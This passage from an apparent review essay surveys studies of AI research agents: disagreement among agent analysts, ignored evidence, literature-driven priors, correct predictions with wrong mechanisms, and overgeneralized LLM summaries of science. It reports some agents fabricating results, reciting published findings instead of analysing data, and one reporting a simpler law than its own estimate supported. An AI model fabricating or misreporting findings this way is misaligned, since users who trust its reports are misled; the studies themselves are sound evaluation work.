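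Human teams' conclusions also follow their estimates only loosely. Among the 73 teams, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Nobody told those teams to seek support for the hypothesis, so it is unknown whether they would have resisted such an instruction better than Claude Code did.

### Many AI analysts with the same data

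If agents reach different conclusions from the same data, at least some of those conclusions depend on more than the data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models and three datasets. One dataset came from a well-known study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

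The AI analysts also disagreed, sometimes even about the direction of an effect. Bertran and colleagues gave them five personas, ranging from one that considered the hypothesis implausible to one that was encouraged to search for a supporting analysis. The gap between these two personas in the share of runs that reported support for the hypothesis ranged from 34 to 66 percentage points across datasets. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, which agrees with the result for the planted opinion.

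An AI auditor checked each run for invalid methods and rejected a third of the runs. Excluding these runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. In pilot runs, some agents invented their results entirely. Others repeated the published findings from memory without analysing the data, which is the failure Zhang and Li set out to measure.

Disagreement can also come from a vague question. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because fewer shares can be worth more money when the price rises. Each conclusion follows from the data, but neither supports the general claim that "trading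 volume rose".

This experiment was modelled on a study of 164 human teams, whose estimates varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. The agents' estimates varied by 0.6 to 15 times that uncertainty, depending on the hypothesis. The comparison is loose because the two groups analysed different data.

The agents also used fewer methods than the human teams. Of the human teams, 58% measured relative changes, but none of the 150 agents did, although the wording of their instructions may have steered them away from it. The agents' choices also differed by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one kind of statistic, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose another.

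Agreement among agents is weak evidence that they are right. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares, and the spread of the Codex estimates was less than a fifth of that among the Claude agents. A user who saw only the Codex results might think the question was settled.

Agents also changed their conclusions for reasons unrelated to the data. Written reviews from other AI agents led 42% of the Claude agents to change a measure but left the overall spread about the same. When Gao and Xiao then showed the Claude agents the five top-rated reports, 87% of those that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The data had not changed, and the agents gave no analytical reason for switching.

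### Accuracy by type of statement

An agent can also depart from its results when it combines them with the literature. To test this, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it in their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

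Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The rate was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% (23 of 28) for those based on the literature, and 57.9% (11 of 19) for syntheses, which interpret the two together. With only 19 syntheses, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

The syntheses are the statements most likely to go beyond the dataset, so their lower accuracy matters for external validity. In a study of mouse brains, for example, Kosmos found that cooling raised the levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and concluded that the brain was recycling old material rather than making new nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data recorded only the levels at one moment. Telling the two processes apart requires measuring how fast each one runs.

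A supported statement may still not follow from Kosmos's data. The scientists could use the literature to confirm a statement, so it would count as accurate whether Kosmos had derived it from the mouse data or recalled it from a paper. Distinguishing the two cases would require something like Zhang and Li's altered datasets.

### How often agents ignore evidence

An agent's log can show whether the agent used a result after obtaining it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on tasks from eight areas, such as identifying the ions in a solution or running a molecular simulation. A language model labelled each step in a sample of logs, for example as a hypothesis, a test, evidence or a change of belief.

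The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the logs and made claims without testing them in 53%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%.

As Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, the 68% is the share of 619 tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Some of the ignored evidence may have been unimportant. The share of tasks was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows, where the best agents performed nearly perfectly on the more guided tasks. It was 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. The 26% is hard to interpret because an agent that never encounters contrary evidence has nothing to revise.

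The labels seem fairly reliable, since they agreed with human judgments 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 logs. However, Ríos-García and colleagues tested models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B).

More recent work suggests that models can weigh evidence correctly when explicitly asked to. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether they follow Bayes' rule, which states how much evidence should change a belief. Models broke the rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. When a problem had a single right answer, modern reasoning models calculated it exactly, and they stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. In open-ended research, an agent must also notice that a result bears on its belief and judge how strongly, which is harder than the calculation.

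*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that had to record its confidence in every hypothesis and link each change to specific evidence. The agent never reversed its view of a hypothesis it had initially given a probability above 0.7. That could be stubbornness or good judgment, depending on how many such hypotheses there were. If each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 50% for three hypotheses and about 1% for twenty.

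### Prior beliefs drawn from the literature

An agent is sometimes right to rely on prior knowledge. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies its prior odds for a hypothesis by the strength of the new evidence, so a strong, well-founded belief should survive a weak contrary result.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that beliefs drawn from published research are often unreliable. Journals favour positive results, so a model trained on their papers learns from too many successes and too few failures. The paper defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, of which about 36% replicated.

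A gap that large can change what an agent should conclude from its own data. Suppose an experiment finds no effect, a result five times as likely if the effect is absent as if it is real. For an agent that starts with a probability of 0.92 that the effect is real, the odds fall from 11.5 to 1 to 2.3 to 1, which leaves a probability of about 0.70. An agent that starts at 0.36 ends at about 0.10. Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly, but only the second would report that the effect is probably absent.

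Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control drains a limited resource. Many early papers supported it, but in 2016 a large study across several laboratories found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieved only the early papers could propose it as a promising research direction.

Chauhan acknowledges that the estimates are rough. They come from fields chosen because their replication problems are well documented, and a failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Chauhan also suggests that retrieval, writing and automated review could together multiply the distortion by about 2.18, but that figure is the product of three assumed numbers.

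A literature skewed toward successes does not prove that models trained on it are skewed the same way, since their training data also includes reports of failed replications. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) treats this as an open question. It proposes having models predict the outcomes of 200–500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start, to see whether they predict too many successes.

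### How good the priors are

Language models often predict the results of machine learning experiments correctly. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of existing programs. About half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 76%. The models showed no general tendency to predict that changes would work.

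The models were worse at predicting the size of a change. Even Opus 5.5's predictions explained only about half of the variance in outcomes ($R^2 = 0.49$). The predictions rose by only 0.61 units for each unit of actual change, from which Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. But an unsure forecaster should predict less extreme values than those that occur. Someone reading a forecast would find it more useful to know how much actual changes rose with the predictions. That slope is 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.8, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8 units, and by this measure its predictions were slightly too large.

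An expectation that is right 82% of the time is useful for choosing which experiments to run, but it is a poor substitute for their results. An agent that reported such expectations as findings would get the direction wrong in nearly one study in five.

Predictions are less dependable in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models answered 14–26% correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts. These scores are not comparable with the 82%, because many questions required a number or an explanation instead of a direction.

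The experts' one clear advantage was in judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without the experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest, but an agent with this weakness cannot tell which of its beliefs are reliable enough to justify rejecting a surprising measurement.

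An agent should keep its prior beliefs separate from its findings, even when those beliefs are correct. Sonnet 5 could have reported that RHO was most active in cones in this dataset and added that this contradicts established biology and may be a labelling error, so that readers could weigh both. If ten agents study ten populations and each reports what it already believed, the reports will agree even where the populations differ, and someone comparing them would find no effect modifiers.

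## Claims that reach beyond the conditions an agent tested

Even when an agent's conclusion follows from its data, how widely the agent should state it depends on why the result occurred. Suppose an agent finds in ten training runs that sorting texts by length helps. Two explanations fit those runs, and they imply different limits on the claim. If sorting helps because each training batch then holds texts of similar length, the gain should vanish for a model trained on one text at a time. If it helps because short texts are easier, the gain should vanish wherever short texts are not easier.

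*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) tested whether agents get such explanations right, using a physics problem in which several promising results weaken or reverse when one condition changes.

### Telling two particles apart by their light

The agents worked with a simulated light sensor in glacial ice, of the kind used in neutrino detectors. It registers Cherenkov light, which a charged particle gives off when it travels through ice faster than light does. A muon crosses the ice in a long straight line and emits this light at a fixed angle, so only one short stretch of its track sends light directly to the sensor. That light arrives first, within a few nanoseconds. A few photons arrive later, some deflected by the ice and some from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron instead sets off a shower of particles a few metres across, and the shower's light arrives over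 about 10 nanoseconds.

A sound way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the fraction of an event's photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. When the particle passes 10 metres from the sensor, this fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, only about four photons per event reach the sensor, so a run of 50 events can't reliably show a difference.

Eulig asked agents whether arrival times at one sensor can distinguish the two particles at distances of 10 to 25 metres. Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts with each of four prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made one attempt per prompt. Eulig counted an attempt as faulty if the agent's own data supported its result, but the agent defended that result with an explanation the data contradict or with a general rule based on only one or two distances.

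| Prompt | What the agent received besides the question | Faulty Claude runs | Faulty Gemini runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | No suggested measure | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step procedure | Instructions to plan, run, revise, challenge and then conclude | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct measure | The early-light fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading background | A false claim that electrons produce more early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

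None of the five open-ended Claude runs settled on the sound measure. The conference abstract of *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* counts 4 of 8 Gemini runs as faulty instead of 3. The extra one is an open-ended run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres. Its measure would rank a random muon event above a random electron event only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's text classes this run as a different kind of failure because the result itself was wrong.

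### Why a wrong explanation predicts the wrong limits

The agents in the three faulty open-ended runs all noticed that early light matters, but they measured it against each event's own duration. They calculated the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photon. At 10 metres, this fraction averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light in a sharper early burst. None of them calculated the one-nanosecond fraction, which is higher for muons on the same events and shows that the muon produces the sharper burst.

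The measure mostly reflects how many photons an event has. At 10 metres, the median electron event has 114 photons and the median muon event has 14. An event with more photons is more likely to have at least one that arrives very late. A single late photon stretches the event so much that nearly all the others fall in its first quarter.

An invented example shows that photon numbers alone can produce this pattern. Suppose that every photon, from either particle, has a 95% chance of arriving at a random moment in the first 10 nanoseconds and a 5% chance of arriving at 100 nanoseconds. The two particles then have identical timing, and neither has a sharper burst. For an event with $n$ photons, the average fraction in the first quarter is very nearly

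$$
F(n) = \underbrace{(1 - 0.95^n) - 0.05}_{\text{events with a late photon}} + \underbrace{0.95^n \cdot \frac{n+2}{4n}}_{\text{events without one}}
$$

| Photons in the event | Chance of at least one late photon | Average fraction in the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 99.7% | 0.95 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.44 |

At 10 metres, these figures would separate electrons from muons, 0.95 to 0.60. At 25 metres, where both particles leave about four photons, the two would tie at 0.44. The agents' own data had a similar tie, at 0.51.

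The two explanations imply different results at 25 metres. An electron's shower is just as compact when it is farther away, so if compactness caused the separation, the difference should still exist and collecting more events should reveal it. If the number of photons caused it, the difference should disappear once the photon counts are equal, however many events the agent collects. Eulig pooled about 500 events per particle from other runs at 25 metres and found that the order had reversed slightly, to 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons.

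In transportability terms, the number of photons is an effect modifier, but an agent that attributes the measure's success to the shower's shape has no reason to adjust for it and would expect the measure to work at any particle energy that leaves the shower compact. The measure might fail even at 10 metres in a real detector. According to the prompt, real detectors typically reconstruct only about ten light pulses per event, and if that held for both particles, most of the difference in numbers would disappear.

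### A false explanation beside an honest limit

The three open-ended agents saw their separation fade with distance and limited their claims accordingly. A reader who used the measure only within the stated range would get good results, but the false explanation would mislead anyone who used it to predict an untested case, such as another energy. An agent can state the limits of a result correctly and still explain it wrongly, so checking the wording of claims for overgeneralization would not have caught the false explanations in these three runs.

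The faulty Claude run with the misleading background overgeneralized. All five agents given that prompt found and reported that electrons do not produce more early light. One of them chose a different measure, the standard deviation of an event's arrival times. It argued that a muon's long track gives its light a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, and it assumed this held at every distance. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the one-nanosecond fraction, claiming that the direction of the difference varied, although the fraction was higher for muons at all three distances in the table.

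This agent had already run the experiment that contradicted its rule. It needed to compare the rule with its own results, and a bigger budget would not have helped. The drift-detection agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied made a different mistake. It had no explanation for why the six statistics it tried had failed, so it had little basis for ruling out signals it had never tested.

The faulty Gemini runs also produced general claims about the spread of arrival times. With the five-step procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted that arrival times would be more spread out for electrons than for muons at every distance, but in its own data they were more spread out for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

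Flash's other faulty run is a more debatable case, and another annotator might reasonably have passed it. The agent called the spread a "robust indicator" because muon events are broader, but it reported that the order reversed at 25 metres in its data and attributed the reversal to scattered light. When Eulig pooled many runs, muon events were broader at 25 metres too, so the reversal was noise. Flash's conclusion was too strong for its data, but it disclosed the exception, and its rule had the right direction at that distance.

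### Prompts that ask for limits

All five Claude agents that received the correct measure reported that it became unreliable at 25 metres. Their prompt included a request for the measure's failure modes, with distance and low photon counts as examples, so the open-ended runs are the better guide to what an agent does unprompted.

The five-step procedure also required the agent to name one way each conclusion could fail at another distance or energy. None of the five Claude runs was faulty, but four ended with a measure and no explanation for it. Three of these counted photons, and one combined several features in a statistical classifier. Eulig's rule applies only to explanations that an agent gives, so the procedure may have prevented false explanations mainly by leading agents to stop explaining. Counting photons also doesn't answer the question, which was about arrival times.

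Those four agents had calculated an early-light fraction, but their windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds were too wide to isolate the muon's sharp burst. They saw only a weak separation and dropped the idea.

Both Gemini models made faulty general claims despite following the same procedure as Claude. They ran in different software, which may be part of the reason. With one run per model, the result is little more than a reason not to assume that a prompt which works for one model will work for another.

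The Claude comparison is also small. If the procedure made no difference, all three faulty runs among the ten would still land in the same group of five about one time in six. All 28 runs used one simulator, and Eulig alone classified them after they had finished, but others can recompute the numbers behind each decision from the released simulation data. By late 2026, newer models had replaced all three that Eulig tested. The study cannot show how common this failure is. Eulig claims only that it exists, and the contradictions in the agents' own tables support that claim well.

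### The case for judging outcomes alone

One could object that explanations hardly matter if the results are right. A laboratory that only needs to sort particles at 10 metres could use the three agents' measure without caring why it works. Checking explanations takes expert time, while checking results on new data from the same source is usually easy. In mathematics, the outcome can be all that counts, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes doubts about how models reason, but also reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

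Eulig accepts that judging outcomes is enough when the conditions of use match the conditions of the test, that is, when the overlap condition holds. A proof meets this condition trivially because a theorem contains its own conditions. When an empirical claim extends to untested conditions, its support has to come from the explanation because the data don't cover them.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) shows that an agent can pass a prediction test without finding the correct law. A Claude Code agent had to infer a law of motion from data in simulated worlds where familiar laws were slightly changed. In one world, drag grew with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. All five runs in this world predicted new trajectories accurately enough to pass, but only one recovered the law. In one of the other four, the agent estimated the power at about 1.54 but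 reported proportional drag because that was simpler.

The agent's simpler law, in which drag is proportional to speed, passed every test because the test trajectories hardly distinguished it from the true law, in which drag grows as speed to the power 1.6. The two laws diverge quickly at higher speeds. If both give the same drag at some speed, then at ten times that speed the simpler law predicts ten times the drag, while the true figure is $10^{1.6} \approx 40$ times. An engineer who used the reported law at that higher speed would underestimate the drag by a factor of four.

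Outcome tests can also reject a correct explanation. In Chauhan's altered version of gravity, four of five runs recovered the law, but only one predicted the orbits well enough to pass, perhaps because small errors built up over many orbits. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned runs, so the rates are provisional, but they establish that a run can recover the correct law and still predict poorly, and that the reverse can also happen.

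The problem extends beyond invented worlds. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which includes tasks with existing scientific data, also found that a law's predictive fit did not reliably show that it was scientifically valid.

### Conditions that agents never explore

A prediction test is especially weak when it covers the same narrow conditions as the agent's experiments. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, placed agents in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics and scored their predictions and explanations separately. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation. In one world, the force changed over time, and an agent missed this because it measured at too few different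 times.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31 earlier runs on the same benchmark. One agent experimented only in conditions where a wrong force law gives the same results as the right one. It reproduced every test trajectory to within the noise but named the wrong law.

He and colleagues also gave an agent a running display of the ranges it had covered and how badly its current law fitted its data. In one world, its explanation scored 1.0, compared with 0.4 for a run without the display. This is weak evidence that showing agents their untested ranges makes them explore those ranges, because it comes from a single pair of runs and the agent made its decisive change of direction in response to the poor fit.

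### Whether newer agents find the boundary

Two benchmarks from October 2026 score the scope of a claim more directly. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models explore simulated rooms, 14 of which each had one altered law. In one room, for example, a constant force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for a while. A judge model marked a report correct only if the report identified the law, the objects it covers, and the conditions that trigger it. The judge separately marked whether the agent's experiments supported everything in the report.

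GPT-6 Astra's reports were supported in 97.6% of runs but correct in only 19.0%. One report established that the red balls Astra had tested attract each other, and it appropriately left open how the attraction depends on distance and whether it applies to other red balls. Astra typically stopped after about 40 of its 100 turns, so it could have tried to settle those questions. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference.

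Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern. It identified the law in 16.7% of runs, nearly as often as Astra, but none of its reports passed the check for support. This may exaggerate the difference, since a single unjustified claim fails a whole report. Opus 5 also used about twice as many turns, so it probably had more findings to report and more chances to make a mistake. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company as Astra, and Yang and colleagues did not check its judgments against human annotators.

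Yang and colleagues then added another limit to the red ball's law, so that the force also stops whenever a blue ball is inside a marked square. Astra had found the original law in a third of its runs but never found the version with the added limit. In one case, it saw the red ball move but didn't connect the motion to the blue ball's position. Its experiments still supported all of its reports. There were very few runs, but they illustrate how an agent can avoid overclaiming and still miss where a law stops applying.

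*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) required agents to state the conditions under which their proposed law applies. A judge scored each explanation on three criteria, including whether it stayed within the evidence. In one group of tasks, agents had to find altered versions of recently published laws without candidate formulas. When agents chose their own experiments, GPT-6 Astra's explanations averaged 0.99 out of 1. Its predictions were accurate enough in 98.6% of runs, but it found the exact law in only 16.7%.

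Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physical relationship. A polynomial can follow almost any smooth law closely inside the range of the data but diverge from it outside. The benchmark tests predictions only within each law's declared range, so it would not expose that error. A high explanation score does not guarantee good predictions even inside the range. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.82 on explanations in the same tasks, but its predictions were accurate enough in only 5.6% of runs.

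These explanation scores warrant some caution because they average three criteria and Astra judged every model, including itself. *EurekaBench* (2026) requires judges to extrapolate from an agent's stated mechanism to work out which further conclusions it supports, which comes closer to testing whether an explanation predicts the right limits. However, *EurekaBench* warns that judges may accept a confidently stated conclusion without establishing that it follows from the mechanism.

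## How AI-written summaries word a study's conclusions

An agent can correctly identify the limits of a result and still leave them out of its summary. In a hypothetical trial, 60% of patients who took a drug recovered within a month, compared with 50% of those who took a placebo. The agent could report what happened by writing "Patients in this trial recovered more often with the drug." If it instead writes "The drug improves recovery" from the same numbers, a reader could apply the claim to children, to people with a milder illness, or to someone who takes the drug for a year.

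The second sentence no longer refers to the patients in the trial. It also replaces the past tense, which ties a result to one occasion, with the present, which suggests that the result holds generally. A summary could go further and turn the finding into advice, such as "Doctors should prescribe the drug". Whether that advice is sound depends on side effects, costs and alternatives, which the trial may not have measured.

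Linguists call a sentence like "The drug improves recovery" a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some" or "60% of". Generics don't specify how many cases they cover. "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all, and one child who dislikes sweets does not clearly refute it.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example from a study of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The study concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the word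 "safe".

### Whether readers notice the difference

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects readers. They wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three versions: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a scale from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same sentences 50 times each.

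Across all participants, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. These differences are modest, but they come from wording alone. Psychologists read the generics 0.32 points more narrowly than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers read them 0.48 points more narrowly. A scientist who writes a generic may therefore expect readers to infer limits that many will not. Past-tense conclusions were also slightly more credible than generics, so careful wording need not reduce readers' trust.

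The two models rated generics as applying even more widely than laypeople did. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect, only 6% of the human participants chose the generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time, explaining in one case that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek usually chose "the study suggests", as most people did, so not all models favor generics.

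### Comparing 4,900 summaries with their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries written by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts and 600 summarized full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals, and half came from four multidisciplinary journals, including *Science* and *Nature*.

Coders marked a text as "generalized" if any of its result claims was a generic, was in the present tense, or recommended an action. All other texts were "restricted". A third coder checked 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed.

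The table gives the number of generalized texts for the 100 medical abstracts. Of the original abstracts, 20 were generalized. The simple prompt only asked for a summary, the second also advised the model to work "step by step", and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
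| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's best-known finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. Those percentages are the table's figures minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalized. They are net counts, so a summary that narrowed a broad abstract cancels one that broadened a narrow abstract. These models narrowed an abstract in no more than three summaries per hundred.

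Asking for accuracy made generalized summaries more likely in most models and roughly doubled their odds overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its figure fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. The prompt also did not define inaccuracy, so a model could follow it by getting every number right and still leave out the population studied.

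Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect. At a temperature of zero, the least random, the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat applications do not let users change the temperature, so this finding is of little use to people who rely on them.

Newer models were mostly worse than older ones from the same company, except for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings rewards confident, widely applicable answers. They used some models through a programming interface and others through a chat application, which slightly confounds the comparison between generations. The increase in the LLaMA models, from 51 to 89, is not confounded in this way.

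### What the coding can and cannot detect

Generic claims are by definition in the present tense, and so is most advice. Peters and Chin-Yee list the changes by type for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. So for these models, the measure in effect counts summaries that introduced a present-tense result, not summaries that left out the study's population.

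Two of the published examples are both classed as shifts of tense, but the second also turns an association into a cause. In the first, an abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. In the second, an abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o still limited the claim to these women but wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". That is a much more serious change than a shift of tense if a confounder such as income explains the association.

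In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually cautious, and the same authors often go further in their discussion sections. Readers may want a summary to do some of that interpreting. On this view, the study measures how closely models follow the wording of their sources but doesn't show whether they mislead anyone.

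Peters and Chin-Yee anticipate part of this. They accept that generics can be justified and say that they did not judge whether the original conclusions were justified. They judge a summary by what the user requested, and someone who asks only for a summary has not asked for a broader conclusion. That standard is fair for a summary, but it means the 26–73% range measures how often summaries depart from the source, and some of those departures are harmless.

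The comparison with human summaries partly answers Grawitch. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The odds of such conclusions were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. If summarizing required broader wording, the experts should have needed it too.

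But these were experts writing for other experts, as both Grawitch and the study point out. A university press office might do no better than the models. The comparison also left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

The odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of shares. LLaMA 3.3's odds of writing a generalized summary were 39 times those of the original abstracts, but its share of generalized texts was about four and a half times as high (89% versus 20%).

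### How often scientists generalize

Human-written abstracts are a mixed example for the models to follow. Of the original abstracts, 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals were generalized, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. Peters and colleagues also cite earlier surveys of published papers in which many scientists used generics for results from small, unrepresentative samples. The 88% measures only how often the wording was broad, and some of those claims may have had enough evidence behind them.

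With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced 30 more generalized texts than the medical journals had, but only 3 more than the multidisciplinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 14 more than the medical journals and no more than the multidisciplinary ones. Nearly nine in ten multidisciplinary abstracts were already in the present tense, which left the models little room to generalize further. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer models only on medical texts, so the high rates apply to summaries of cautious writing. A model trained on both kinds of journal may have learned the more common style, which would suit clinical trials poorly.

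### Newer models and longer reports

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study on models from 2026. Grawitch tried its three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably find the same changes, but calls the test anecdotal. The test used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and a text about overgeneralization may well make a model less likely to overgeneralize when summarizing it.

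The closest recent evidence comes from a harder task, in which systems research a question and write a report with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems on this task. For each main claim in a report, one model-based agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary results. A model then scored the claim from 1 (faithful to that evidence) to 5, where 3 or more meant the claim was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

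On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring fault was turning a result from one setup into a general conclusion, which Singha Roy and colleagues call scope expansion. For instance, one report stated that models based on self-attention need "substantially fewer parameters". The cited papers supported the claim that these models need less computation in particular comparisons, and such models often have as many parameters as competing models or more. The score also covers overconfidence and unsupported combinations of findings, so there is no separate rate for scope expansion.

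The percentages are rough, because only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more also got 3 or more from a human annotator. Still, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini is probably too large to come from the judge alone. The Claude models were the most restrained summarizers in 2025 but did worse here than the GPT models, so a good record on single abstracts may not carry over to reports that draw on many documents.

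Singha Roy and colleagues also tested a remedy by giving two of the systems instructions to match each claim to its evidence, the full text of the documents those systems had cited, or both. The table shows the share of claims that still scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
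| Both | 12% | 25% |

In the original runs, Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. They worked mostly from search results, so they could not keep qualifications they had not read. This may also help explain why the two studies disagree about prompts. The instructions here addressed the strength of claims, which is more specific than asking an agent to avoid inaccuracies, and they worked best when the agent had the text it needed to follow them.

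### SciConBench and the loss of qualifiers

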